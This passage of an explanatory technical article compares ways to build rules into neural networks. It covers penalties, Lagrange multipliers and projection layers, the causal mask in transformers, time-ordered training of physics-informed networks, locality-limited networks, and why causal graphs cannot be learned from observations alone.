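A very large weight also slows training. With L = 1000, gradient descent overshoots by more at each step unless the learning rate is below 0.0005. The penalty doesn't affect the difference between the two numbers, but at that learning rate an error in the difference takes about 700 steps to halve. Without the penalty, a single step at a learning rate of 0.5 would remove that error.

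Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) explain in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* that a squared penalty is generally exact only in the limit of infinite weight, whereas a penalty on the absolute size of the violation can be exact at a finite weight. In the theatre example, adding the penalty L × |y₁ + y₂ − 1| puts the minimum of the total loss at a sum of exactly 1 when L is at least 0.2. But the penalty's slope doesn't shrink as the sum approaches 1, so gradient descent with a fixed learning rate keeps stepping back and forth across that value.

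These calculations treat the two outputs as if training could set them directly. In a real network, the same parameters produce the outputs for every input. The penalty covers only the inputs used in training, so the violation can be larger on a new input.

### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that changes during training. The loss becomes

(y₁ − 0.7)² + (y₂ − 0.5)² + λ × (y₁ + y₂ − 1),

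and after each update of the outputs, the training program also updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← λ + η × (y₁ + y₂ − 1),

where η is a step size. While the sum is too high, λ grows and pushes both numbers down. For a given λ the best outputs are 0.7 − λ/2 and 0.5 − λ/2, so the violation is 0.2 − λ. If λ starts at zero, η is 0.5 and the outputs settle before each update, the violation goes from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. The multiplier approaches 0.2 and the outputs approach (0.6, 0.4). For a rule such as "at most 1", the program keeps λ from falling below zero, and λ shrinks when the sum is under the limit.

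An engineer who knew the value 0.2 beforehand could have fixed λ there. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to the common practice of guessing such a weight, though they exempt penalties on the violation itself, such as the squared penalty above. In one test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude. The average was between about 50% and 54% with the 14 smallest weights, and 75% or more with the six largest. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 of them reached the target. The model with a multiplier was right in 84% of cases, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

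Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works, but testing each weight takes a full training run. The multiplier lengthened a run by about 5% in this test and by under 2% in a larger test.

For some problems, no fixed weight works. Suppose we want to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x at most 0.5. The cosine falls as x grows, so the answer is the largest permitted value, π/6. With a fixed weight c, training minimises cos x + c × sin x, which is always lowest at an end of the range. If c is below 1, the result is π/2, which violates the constraint. If c is above 1, the result is 0, which satisfies it but gives the largest cosine. Ordinary multiplier updates don't converge on this problem either, and Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped version to reach π/6.

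The multiplier's target in the classifier test was an average over the training data, so a model can meet it and still break a rule that must hold for each input. Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data.

### Projection onto the permitted outputs

A projection layer is a final calculation that replaces the network's raw output with the nearest permitted one. If the rule is a set of linear equations Ay = b, the nearest permitted output to z is

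P(z) = z − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Az − b).

For the theatre company, A is the row (1, 1) and b is 1. The raw output (0.7, 0.5) gives Az − b = 0.2 and AAᵀ = 2, so the formula subtracts 0.1 from each number. The result, (0.6, 0.4), sums to exactly 1. The corrected numbers sum to 1 for any z, so the rule holds for every input and every parameter setting, apart from rounding error.

*End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of this formula to make forecasts add up and to enforce physical conservation laws. This version can weight the outputs differently. If a change to the first number counts a third as much as a change to the second, the projection lowers the first by 0.15 and the second by 0.05, which gives (0.55, 0.45).

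Gradient descent has to pass through this layer to reach the parameters, and the layer removes part of the gradient. The derivative of the projection is I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix. Here it is the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Suppose the show went ahead, so the loss would fall if the first number rose, and the gradient at the final output is (−1, 0). This gradient is the sum of two parts:

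(−1, 0) = (−0.5, −0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5).

The projection removes the part (−0.5, −0.5), which would raise both numbers and so change their sum. It keeps the part (−0.5, 0.5), which would raise the first number and lower the second equally. Training can therefore move the output freely among the permitted values, but it never corrects the sum of the raw outputs. For example, the projection maps raw outputs of (0.7, 0.5) and (10.6, 10.4) to the same result, (0.6, 0.4).

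This loss of information is harmless when the constraint is an equation, but it can stop training when the constraint is an inequality. Suppose an output may not exceed 1, the raw output is 1.5 and the right answer is 0.8. The projection gives 1, which is still too high. A small change in the raw output leaves the result at 1, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, call this gradient saturation. Their method instead moves every raw output towards a chosen point inside the permitted region, in a way that gives different raw outputs different results. The gradient then doesn't vanish in any direction. But the result can never lie exactly on the boundary, so if the right answer is 1, the raw output has to grow without limit to approach it.

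It also matters whether the projection is applied during training. The first section's model of the leading man's illness predicts 0.43 if the leading lady is ill and 0.12 if she is well. Suppose an engineer requires the two predictions to be equal so that the model will be right on the night of the virus. Projecting the trained model's outputs onto this rule gives about 0.27 for both. If the projection is applied during training, the model instead learns the single number that best fits the records, which is 0.17, his overall rate of illness. That is right for the night of the virus, but on an ordinary night when the leading lady is ill, 0.43 would be the better prediction.

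### Limits, many limits and curved limits

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extended the projection to lower and upper limits that can change with the input x:

l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ u(x).

Their layer computes

P(z) = z + A⁺[ReLU(l − Az) − ReLU(Az − u)],

where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ and ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A limit that the raw output already respects therefore contributes nothing. If both limits on the theatre company's sum are 1, the formula again gives (0.6, 0.4). If the rule is that the first output must be at least as large as the second, it turns (3, 5) into (4, 4). With several limits the result isn't always the nearest permitted output, because the layer moves parallel to the boundaries of the limits already met.

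The guarantee requires that, for each input, some output satisfies all the limits and no row of A(x) is a linear combination of the others. So there can't be more rows than outputs, though each row can have both a lower and an upper limit. Two probabilities that must sum to 1 and can't be negative break the second condition, because they need three rows for two outputs. Projecting a raw output of (1.4, −0.2) onto the sum constraint alone gives (1.3, −0.3), which still includes a negative probability.

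Min and Azizan tested HardNet on an optimisation problem with 100 outputs, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet satisfied every constraint and came within about 1.3% of the value that a conventional solver found. It took 6.7 milliseconds on the test problems, compared with 1,182 for the solver. A network trained with penalties needed only 0.4 milliseconds but broke all 50 equations, by 0.1 on average. HardNet took much longer to train, at 1,344 seconds compared with 78 for the network trained with penalties.

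The constraint can also improve accuracy. In a smaller test, Min and Azizan trained networks to fit a curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them between −2 and 2. They also supplied limits that the true curve obeys. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for an unconstrained network and 2.36 for one trained with penalties for breaking the limits. The limits gave HardNet information about the regions without training data, where there were no points at which to apply the penalties.

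*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed the condition on the rows. It allows any number of linear limits that depend on the input, as long as the limits change continuously with the input and some output always satisfies them all. If the raw output is permitted, the layer keeps it. Otherwise, the layer goes through selections of the limits and, for each one, computes a point where the selected limits hold as equations. It discards every point that breaks another limit and returns the nearest of the rest. For (1.4, −0.2), it discards (1.3, −0.3) because the second number is negative, and returns (1, 0), the nearest remaining point. A second trained network, left out of this example, can also slide these points along a boundary to find a better one.

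With m limits, there can be up to 2ᵐ − 1 selections. Zhao and colleagues ran a test with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. Each equation counts as two inequalities, which makes 11 limits and 1,023 selections. CAffNet took about 1.3 seconds to solve 1,000 test problems, about 20 times faster than a conventional solver but more than 700 times slower than HardNet. A version that skips many selections took 0.7 seconds and gave the same results. HardNet's outputs violated nearly all the equations, though only slightly. Its guarantee did not apply because the test had more limits than its conditions allow.

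Zhao and colleagues also had a simulated robot drive around obstacles. With CAffNet in place during training, the robot got close to its goal without a collision. It got stuck near an obstacle when they added the projection only after training. The collision-free robot's score for distance and effort, where lower is better, was about twice as high as those of robots with HardNet or penalties, both of which hit obstacles.

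Some limits are curved. Suppose the two outputs describe a direction of travel as an arrow of length 1, so that y₁² + y₂² = 1. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles such limits by replacing the curve with a straight-line approximation near the current output, projecting the output onto that line, and repeating. The arrow (0.7, 0.5) violates the limit by 0.26. One full-length step moves it to about (0.82, 0.59) and reduces the violation to 0.023, and a second reduces it to 0.0001. The method shortens each step slightly, because full-length steps can get stuck alongside a curved boundary that the output already respects.

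By their theorem, each step shrinks the violation by at least a fixed factor, so enough steps bring it below any chosen tolerance. The theorem requires that the constraint formulas vary smoothly and that the violation's gradient not reach zero before the violation does. The second condition fails in the arrow example when the raw output is (0, 0). Every direction is equally good there, so the gradient is zero and the output never moves.

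In the test by Goertzen and colleagues, a network with 50 outputs and 80 constraints planned ten steps for a simple vehicle. Even after the HardNet++ layer had repeated its correction 500 times for each plan, the largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058, compared with 0.209 for a network with penalties. The plans were 1.4% worse than optimal on average, compared with 25% with penalties. An older method called DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly, but its plans were 14% worse than optimal and its largest violations of the other limits were bigger. HardNet++ therefore keeps violations small, a weaker guarantee than HardNet's zero violations.

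Projection can be slow for large sets of linear rules too. In *T-SKM-Net*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed the projection of 10,000 numbers onto 5,000 equations and 5,000 inequalities. A leading commercial solver took 104 seconds. Their method, which repeatedly corrects the worst violation in a random sample of the rules, took 23 seconds and left a largest violation of about one millionth. Both are too slow for a model that has to project thousands of outputs at every training step.

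### What a constrained network can still represent

A constraint might prevent a network from representing the functions it should learn. For example, a network that always answers (0.5, 0.5) obeys the sum rule but is useless. By the universal approximation theorem for ordinary networks, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs and any tolerance, some sufficiently large network stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the range. Universal approximation under constraints means that if the target function obeys the rule at every input, some network with the constraint built in comes as close to it as desired and also obeys the rule everywhere.

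Min and Azizan prove this for HardNet by starting with an unconstrained network that is already close to the target. Because the target satisfies the constraint, projecting the network's output can increase its distance from the target by at most a fixed factor, so a close enough starting network keeps the projected output as close as needed. In the theatre example, the distance never increases. If the true probabilities are (0.65, 0.35), the raw output (0.7, 0.5) is 0.16 away and the projected output (0.6, 0.4) is 0.07 away. Zhao and colleagues, and Schneider and Kuhn, prove similar theorems for their methods.

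The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but gradient descent may not find them, for example because gradients saturate. The theorem also doesn't apply when the target function violates the constraint, because no constrained network, however large, can approximate such a function arbitrarily well.

### Designs that cannot break the rule

Some networks need no correction because their formula can produce only permitted outputs. Softmax, which the first section mentioned, is the best-known case:

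softmax(z₁, z₂) = (e^z₁, e^z₂) / (e^z₁ + e^z₂).

For (0.7, 0.5) it gives about (0.55, 0.45). It never gives a negative number, so it also satisfies the rule that HardNet's formula could not enforce. Like Schneider and Kuhn's method, it can only approach some answers, in this case probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.

An even simpler design has the network predict only the first number and calculates the second as 1 minus the first, which gives (0.7, 0.3). Min and Azizan point out that this can fail when the rule changes with the input. If the rule is x × y₁ + (x − 1) × y₂ = 1, then y₁ drops out at x = 0 and y₂ drops out at x = 1, so neither number can always be calculated from the other.

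The three methods turn the same raw output into (0.6, 0.4), (0.55, 0.45) and (0.7, 0.3). All three results satisfy the rule exactly, so choosing a method adds an inductive bias beyond the rule itself.

A design can also control how the output changes with the input. A longer bus trip on the same road should never take less time than a shorter one, so the predicted time should be a monotone function of distance, one that never falls as the distance grows. A small network computes

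f(x) = v₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + …,

where σ is a fixed function that never decreases. Its slope is the sum of the terms vᵢ × wᵢ × σ′(wᵢx + bᵢ). If all the weights v and w are positive, every term is zero or more and the function can't fall. The engineer writes each weight as e^p and lets gradient descent change p freely. The offsets b need no restriction.

Wiedemann and colleagues compared such a design with the other methods. Each network learned from 100 noisy points on a curve that rises except for a stretch where it falls slightly, which they included to make the task harder. They ran each method 100 times and checked the slope at 10,000 points. Their own method, neural slack variables, trains a second network whose output is always positive and pulls the first network's slope towards that output. The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a squared penalty.

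| Method | Runs with no violation | Points with a falling slope | Average error on the data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 of 100 | 24% | 0.078 | 22.8 s |
| Penalty | 2 of 100 | 0.6% | 0.092 | 32.4 s |
| Lagrange multipliers | 2 of 100 | 2.0% | 0.091 | 29.4 s |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 of 100 | 0.5% | 0.093 | 32.9 s |
| Neural slack variables | 100 of 100 | 0% | 0.096 | 44.7 s |
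| Monotone by design | 100 of 100 | 0% | 0.085 | 27.6 s |

Multipliers do much worse here than in the classifier test by Ramirez and colleagues, probably because a single average is easier to control than the slope at every point. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call constraint drift. Where the rule holds, the penalty is zero and gives no gradient, so further steps to fit the data can push the slope back below zero before the penalty acts again. Multipliers also fall to zero where the rule holds, which has the same effect.

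Of the constrained methods, the design with restricted weights has the lowest error and trains fastest. It is also the only one whose result holds between the 10,000 points as well as at them. But the networks were tiny and had a single input. Wiedemann and colleagues also note that restricted designs can be harder to train and tend to favour overly smooth curves. These designs exist for only a few simple properties, such as monotonicity and convexity.

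### The case for penalties

A penalty only needs a differentiable formula. It requires no other changes to the training program and works for rules that no known projection or design can enforce. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reports that engineers mostly avoided multipliers in deep networks and preferred penalties, which take less computing and need no second set of updates.

The violations that remain may also be harmless. The penalised networks in the table had few falling points, and the steepest wrong slope in each run averaged only 0.0003. Even a slight inconsistency in option prices, which Wiedemann and colleagues study, can let a trader make a riskless profit, but a much larger one could be acceptable in a bus timetable. In a robot test by Min and Azizan, HardNet's routes scored 8% worse on the test's objective than those of a network trained with penalties. The penalised network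 broke the safety rule, but that rule required more than missing the obstacles, and the robot still appears to avoid them in the example Min and Azizan plot.

A penalty also does less harm when the rule is wrong. Suppose the company sometimes postpones a show, so the true probabilities of a performance and a cancellation are 0.6 and 0.3. A network with the projection will give (0.65, 0.35) no matter how many nights it learns from. With a penalty of weight 0.1, the best outputs are about (0.61, 0.31), and the engineer may notice from their sum of 0.92 that something is missing.

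Penalties can prepare a network for a stricter method. In *DiffSlack*, Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026) project a car's planned path onto 200 curved limits for collisions, turns and spacing. The projection is guaranteed to converge only if the planned path is already close to a permitted one, so they train with penalties first and switch the projection on later. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues often leave their layer off until the last 10 to 20% of training.

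Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences and for rules without a clear threshold, but not for non-negotiable requirements. Lowering a penalty's weight relaxes the rule but looks like routine tuning. Engineers can't change a stated limit unnoticed, and anyone can check the finished model against it. This is a good argument for stating the requirement as a limit, but it doesn't show that training with multipliers will meet that limit. The monotone test suggests that it often won't when the rule covers every input.

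### Rules that have no formula

All these methods need the rule written as a formula whose variables are the model's inputs or outputs. The sum rule can be written this way because both of its terms are outputs. Time order can too when each input has a date, which a causal mask relies on. So can the ban on causal loops when the model outputs a table of arrows.

A formula can also be an imperfect translation of the rule people care about. In the robot tests, the rule is to avoid obstacles, but the network outputs speeds and turns, so the researchers used the robot's equations of motion to convert the rule into limits on those outputs. If a real robot's brakes are weaker than assumed, the robot can crash even when every output is within the limits. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers only the constraints someone has specified, and does not ensure that the list is complete or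 that the model of the system is accurate.

Even a simple physical law can't be imposed directly on pixels. The test of thrown balls in the previous section compared a ball's height with its range, and in a model that outputs positions this ratio would be an ordinary equation. A video generator outputs colours, so a second program has to find the ball first. If that program is a neural network, an engineer can build a penalty or a projection on its answers, but the guarantee then covers only those answers, not the ball itself. A projection makes the smallest change that satisfies the formula, and this may be a faint pattern in the pixels that changes the second network's answer but not the ball's path.

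The principle "Every event has a cause" is even harder to enforce. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and no part of that output represents an event or a causal link between two events. Adding a detector for events and causes wouldn't solve the problem. The sentence "The window broke" mentions no cause, but it is consistent with the principle because the writer may have left the cause out. A video of a window breaking is also consistent with it if the person who threw the stone is out of view. The principle therefore rules out no particular text or video, so there is no violation for a penalty to measure or a projection to correct.

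## Can time order and a limited speed of influence be built in?

Time order and a limited speed of influence are the easiest causal principles to enforce, because an engineer can enforce them by leaving inputs out of a formula. If the formula for Tuesday's forecast contains only measurements from Monday and earlier, no setting of its parameters can make Wednesday's weather affect the forecast.

### The causal mask

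Most language models are transformers, and they apply this idea to the positions of words in a text. A transformer represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position collect information from other positions. For each position i, the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each a list of numbers, and then goes through four steps.

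1. It computes a score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d for every position j, where d is the length of the query. A high score means that position j matters to position i.
2. It replaces sᵢⱼ with minus infinity for every later position, j > i. This is the causal mask.
3. It applies softmax to the scores for position i, which gives weights wᵢⱼ that sum to one.
4. It outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ wᵢⱼvⱼ.

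Suppose a text has three words and the scores for the second position are 1, 2 and 3. Without the mask, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the third word has the most influence. The mask changes the third score to −∞. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the weights become 0.27, 0.73 and exactly 0.

The mask has to come before the softmax. If the layer set the third weight to zero afterwards, the other two would stay at 0.09 and 0.24. Softmax divides by a sum that includes the third score, so those two values depend on it and would leak information about the third word into the second position.

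In the first layer, then, the output at position i depends only on words 1 to i, since the layer's other operations treat each position separately. The second layer computes its output at position i from first-layer outputs at positions up to i, so that output also depends only on words 1 to i, and the same is true of every later layer. Changing the words after position i therefore can't change the final output at i. This holds for every text and every setting of the parameters, so the mask is a hard constraint.

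The causal mask has little to do with causes. A language model learns to predict the next word at every position of a training text at once, and without the mask the second position could copy the third word. Later words still influence the parameters, because an error at the tenth word changes the same parameters that the model uses at the second.

A causal convolution gives the same guarantee without a mask. Its output at time t is

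yₜ = w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + … + wₖxₜ₋ₖ,

and the formula has no weights for later inputs. It also limits how far back a layer can reach. With k = 2, one layer reaches two steps back and ten layers reach twenty. Engineers who want a longer memory space the inputs further apart in each successive layer. If each layer uses two inputs and the gap doubles from 1 to 512, ten layers reach 1,023 steps back.

### Words in order, events out of order

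In the sentence "The window broke because a ball hit it", the ball hits first, but "broke" is the third word and "ball" is the sixth. When the model computes its numbers for "broke", the mask stops it from using "ball", so no information can pass from the cause to the effect. The model can still use "broke" to predict "ball", which is sensible because a broken window is evidence of what happened to it.

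The mask works the same way when the words happen to follow the order of events, as in "A ball hit the window, so it broke." It would also permit "The window broke, so a ball hit it." A model that gives this second sentence a low probability learned to do so from its training texts. The mask also doesn't prevent language models from mistaking the order in which events are mentioned for causation, an error that appeared in the tests on invented events.

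The mask is more useful when each position holds a dated measurement, but the date has to be when the event happened. A hospital database may record a fever on Monday and the infection that caused it on Wednesday, when the laboratory result arrives. If the mask uses these entry dates, the model can use the fever to predict the infection but can't use the infection to predict the fever. To use event dates instead, the engineer would need to know when the infection began.

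Knowing the order of events rules out some causes but doesn't identify the right one. Suppose the leading lady of the theatre company always reports sick at four o'clock and the leading man at five. His illness can't have caused hers, provided they fall ill in the order they report it. But her illness could have caused his, or something else, such as bad food, could have caused both. A model with a causal mask can still use her report to predict his. If bad food usually causes both illnesses, a model trained on ordinary nights will overestimate his risk on a night when she is ill from a virus instead.

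### Equations solved at all times at once

Time order is harder to build into a physics-informed neural network, which approximates the solution of a physical equation. The network takes a time t and a place x as inputs and outputs a quantity such as the temperature there. The training program picks many times and places, measures how far the output is from satisfying the equation at each, and adds up the squares of these errors. It also adds penalties for missing the known starting state and boundary conditions. The network has no sequence of positions to mask, and the same parameters determine its output at every time, so changing them can alter the solution at all times.

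This means a network can reach zero loss with a wrong answer. Suppose a colony of bacteria weighs 1 gram at the start and grows at a rate equal to its weight u, so that u′ = u with time in hours. It should weigh 2.7 grams after one hour and 20 after three. But u = 0 also satisfies the equation, because an extinct colony doesn't grow. If the training program checks the equation only once an hour, the network can start at 1 gram with the right growth rate, drop to zero within the first hour, and stay there. Its loss is then zero, even though its answer is wrong at every check after the start.

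More checks in the first hour would reveal the drop, but they would be a small part of an average over all times. *Causality-guided adaptive sampling method for physics-informed neural networks* (2024) cites this average as the reason the networks tend to fit the equation before they satisfy the starting conditions.

*CI-PINN* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies an ordinary network to the Allen–Cahn equation, a standard test problem that describes how a mixture separates into two phases. The network violated the equation most at early times. The violations were smaller at later times, but the error in the solution remained large because the later part followed the equation from the wrong starting point. Early violations also carry more weight in an error bound that the paper quotes. A violation at time s contributes to the bound on the squared error at time t with a factor of e^((α +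 1)(t − s)), where α is zero or more and depends on the equation. Even if α is zero, a violation two time units before t counts about 7.4 times as much as one at t.

Wang, Sankaran and Perdikaris (2022), in *Respecting causality is all you need for training physics-informed neural networks*, proposed a simple change to the loss. Es'kin, Davydov and colleagues (2023), in *About optimal loss function for training physics-informed neural networks under respecting causality*, write out the formula. Apart from a constant factor, it is

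total loss = Σ wᵢL(tᵢ), with wᵢ = exp(−ε × [L(t₀) + … + L(tᵢ₋₁)]),

where L(tᵢ) is the loss at time tᵢ, the first weight w₀ is 1, and ε sets how strictly training follows the order of time. Take ε = 1. If the losses at all earlier times sum to 5, the weight is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, and training almost ignores time tᵢ. Once the earlier losses have fallen to a total of 0.1, the weight is about 0.90. Training therefore concentrates on the start and moves forward as the fit there improves.

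The training program has to treat the weights on the losses as constants when it computes the gradient. Otherwise it could reduce the weighted total by making the early fit worse. For example, if the losses at two successive times are 0.1 and 5, the weighted total is about 4.6, and raising the first loss to 1 would reduce it to about 2.8.

Wang and colleagues reported accurate solutions for several systems on which earlier physics-informed networks had failed, including the chaotic Lorenz system and turbulent fluid flow. The weights also help users judge when training is finished, since the last weight can be close to 1 only if the loss is small at every earlier time.

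The method affects the order in which a network learns, but it isn't a hard constraint on the solution. No weight reaches zero, so later times always have some influence on the parameters. When all the weights are close to 1, the loss is nearly the ordinary one. The method doesn't change the network's formula, so the trained network can still break the equation or miss the starting state.

The choice of ε also matters greatly. A large value makes training concentrate on the earliest times, and a small one makes the weights nearly equal. *Real-time physics-informed reconstruction of transient fields using sensor guidance* (2025) describes the choice as heuristic and often in need of extensive tuning. Feng and colleagues tried nine values between 0.0001 and 10,000 on each of three equations and compared the best results with those of an ordinary network and their own design, CI-PINN. The table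 gives average errors over five runs.

| Equation | Best ε | Ordinary network | Causal weighting | CI-PINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | 100 | 51.5% | 0.30% | 0.19% |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 0.1 | 47.4% | 16.0% | 0.78% |
| Cahn–Hilliard | 10 | 42.6% | 0.09% | 0.61% |

On the Cahn–Hilliard equation, the tuned weights gave an error one-seventh of CI-PINN's, but most other values of ε gave errors close to the ordinary network's. On the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves, no value of ε worked well.

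CI-PINN puts time into the network's formula. Each layer combines the numbers it computes for time t with a weighted integral of those it computes for the same place at earlier times s. The weight is proportional to (t − s)², so the distant past counts most. As with a causal mask, the output at time t uses nothing computed for later times, but this is also true of an ordinary physics-informed network, which doesn't take later times as inputs either. Training on later times can still change the output at earlier times, because CI-PINN trains the same parameters on all times at once.

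The integral is therefore better described as an inductive bias, and it seems to be a good one. When Feng and colleagues checked the Allen–Cahn equation at only 10 points in time and 64 points in space, CI-PINN's error was 1.4%, compared with 24.5% for causal weighting and 69.8% for the ordinary network.

### One stretch of time after another

A stricter method is to finish the early part of the solution before starting on the later part. *PINNs for Electromagnetic Wave Propagation* (Bulut, 2025) simulates an electromagnetic pulse in a box with perfectly conducting walls. Bulut describes the problem as errors at later times contributing to the gradient, which then changes the network's output at earlier times.

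Bulut divides the simulated period into 20 windows and trains the network on one window at a time. The field at the end of each window becomes a fixed starting state for the next, and no gradient passes back through it. Training on a later window therefore can't change the solution for an earlier one.

Within a window, violations of the equation are weighted by exp(−2τ), where τ runs from 0 at the start of the window to 1 at the end. The weight falls from 1 to about 0.135 and, unlike the weights of Wang and colleagues, doesn't depend on the current loss. The method therefore enforces time order strictly between windows but only encourages it within them.

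The network's average error, measured against a conventional simulation, was 1.01%. With four windows instead of 20, the error was 4.60%, but part of the difference may come from training time, because each window gets its own round of training. Bulut did not test the network without the weights, so their contribution is unknown.

Errors in each window also carry over into the next. In a closed box without losses, the total energy should stay constant, but the network tends to lose a little in every window. Bulut therefore tried two penalties. Requiring the energy to balance at every point reduced the average mismatch in energy from 0.044% to 0.024%. Requiring only that the total energy stay constant doubled the original mismatch to 0.088%. Bulut's explanation is that the network could satisfy this second penalty by letting gains in one place cancel losses in another.

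*Fast training of accurate physics-informed neural networks without gradient descent* (Datar, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes the time order strict throughout. Its Frozen-PINN writes the solution as a sum of terms cᵢ(t) × φᵢ(x), where the spatial functions φᵢ are chosen at random and normally stay fixed. It fits the coefficients cᵢ to the starting state, and a conventional equation solver then carries them forward in small steps. The coefficients at each moment follow from earlier ones, so later errors can't affect them.

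Datar and colleagues report that their method trains up to 100,000 times faster than leading physics-informed networks. For a simple travelling wave, it covered 1,000 seconds of simulated time in 0.94 seconds, with an error below 0.001%. But it achieves this without gradient descent, so it doesn't show how to preserve time order in a model trained by gradient descent.

### A speed limit on information

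A causal mask doesn't limit speed. The first word of a text can affect the thousandth within a single layer, because attention connects every pair of permitted positions directly. To limit speed, an engineer can arrange the data in cells and let each cell see only its neighbours:

hₜ₊₁(x) = f(hₜ(x − r), …, hₜ(x + r)),

where hₜ(x) is the state of cell x after t steps. Information then travels at most r cells per step. If r is 1, a change in cell 1 can't affect cell 100 before step 99. This is true for any function f, so gradient descent can change f freely.

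In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) builds a network called SEAD on this principle. Each cell in SEAD holds one of a few discrete symbols, and the same rule updates every cell at every step. A small convolutional network scores the possible next symbols for each cell, and the cell takes the one with the highest score. This removes small numerical errors, because a slightly wrong score still leads to the same symbol. SEAD stops when no cell changes.

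In the parity task, each output cell should be 1 if the number of ones up to that point is odd, and 0 otherwise. For the input 1011, the correct output is 1101. A cell can find its value by looking at its own input and at the state of the cell to its left: it becomes 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. Starting from 0000, the states are

0000 → 1011 → 1110 → 1100 → 1101.

After one step the first cell is correct, after two steps the first two are correct, and so on. A fifth step changes nothing, so the program stops. An input of length L takes L + 1 steps in this scheme, as Wei measured.

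Binary addition works similarly, with the carry travelling from cell to cell. When the program adds 1 to 1111, the carry has to pass through every digit, but in random numbers most carries stop after a few digits. Rule 110, the third task, is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all follow one simple rule. Each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that patterns under this rule can carry out any computation.

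| Task | Length in training | Longest test | Accuracy | Steps in the longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 16 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,001 |
| Addition, random numbers | 16 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 22 |
| Addition, longest carry | 16 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,001 |
| Rule 110 | 32 | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

These results are less surprising than they look. Under Rule 110 there are only eight possible combinations of a cell and its neighbours. A network that sees just those three cells and gets all eight combinations right will be right in a row of any length, since it can't tell how long the row is. The same applies to parity, where there are four combinations. The design turns a problem about a million digits into a problem about a few, which is a real benefit of building in locality and a shared rule, but the remaining problem is very easy. (The parity test at full length also consisted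 of a single sequence.)

SEAD also learned addition from much more detailed supervision than pairs of numbers and their sums. The training program gave it random states and, for every cell, the correct next symbol under the known rule. Wei acknowledges that this depends on having an "Oracle for single-step transitions" and leaves discovering rules from data for later work. With only questions and final answers, gradient descent would have to work backwards through all the steps, which is slower and may not find the rule. Wei doesn't report results for a transformer trained on the same single steps, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of the design from that of the supervision.

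The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its claims go well beyond the three algorithmic tasks. Wei calls SEAD the successor to the transformer for reasoning and criticises attention for letting a model look ahead. Most language models already prevent this with a causal mask, so only the objection to unlimited speed applies to them. Wei also concedes that direct long-distance connections are useful for language. If a pronoun comes 500 words after the name it refers to, a network with r = 1 needs at least 500 steps to connect them.

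In SEAD, "time" means steps of computation and "distance" means digit positions in a number, so its speed limit is not a physical one. The limit would be physical in a weather model where each cell is a location and each step a fixed interval. With cells 10 km wide, steps of one minute and r = 1, no influence could travel faster than 10 km a minute. Sound covers about 20 km in that time, so the pressure wave from a large explosion would always arrive late, whatever the model learned from its data. With r = 3, the limit would be 30 km a minute. The wave could then arrive on time or too early, and the model could learn the right speed only from its training data.

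## Can a graph of causes and effects be built in?

An engineer enforces time order by leaving later inputs out of a formula. A causal graph can be built in the same way, by including only a variable's direct causes in its formula. But although measurements often come with dates, they don't come with a record of which variables cause which, and collecting more measurements may not reveal this.

### Two coins with identical records

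In model A, someone tosses coin X and then sets coin Y to match it. In model B, someone tosses coin Y and then sets coin X to match. With 1 for heads and 0 for tails, both models produce (1, 1) half the time and (0, 0) the other half. If a bystander places X heads up instead, Y still copies X in model A, so p(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1. In model B, Y is still tossed, so the probability is 0.5.

Both models give the records the same probabilities and therefore have the same loss, so training can't separate them, however many records there are.

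The coins are a typical case. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) proves a causal hierarchy theorem about the three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. The theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level is not enough to answer every question at the next level. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

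There are no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing. For every structural causal model, there is another model that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the variables are correlated, the other model can be one in which a single hidden cause produces them all and none of them affects another. For the coins, this would be a hidden third coin that both X and Y copy. The step from doing to imagining does have exceptions, including model A. Any model that matches A on all observations and interventions must make Y copy X every time, which also determines the counterfactuals.

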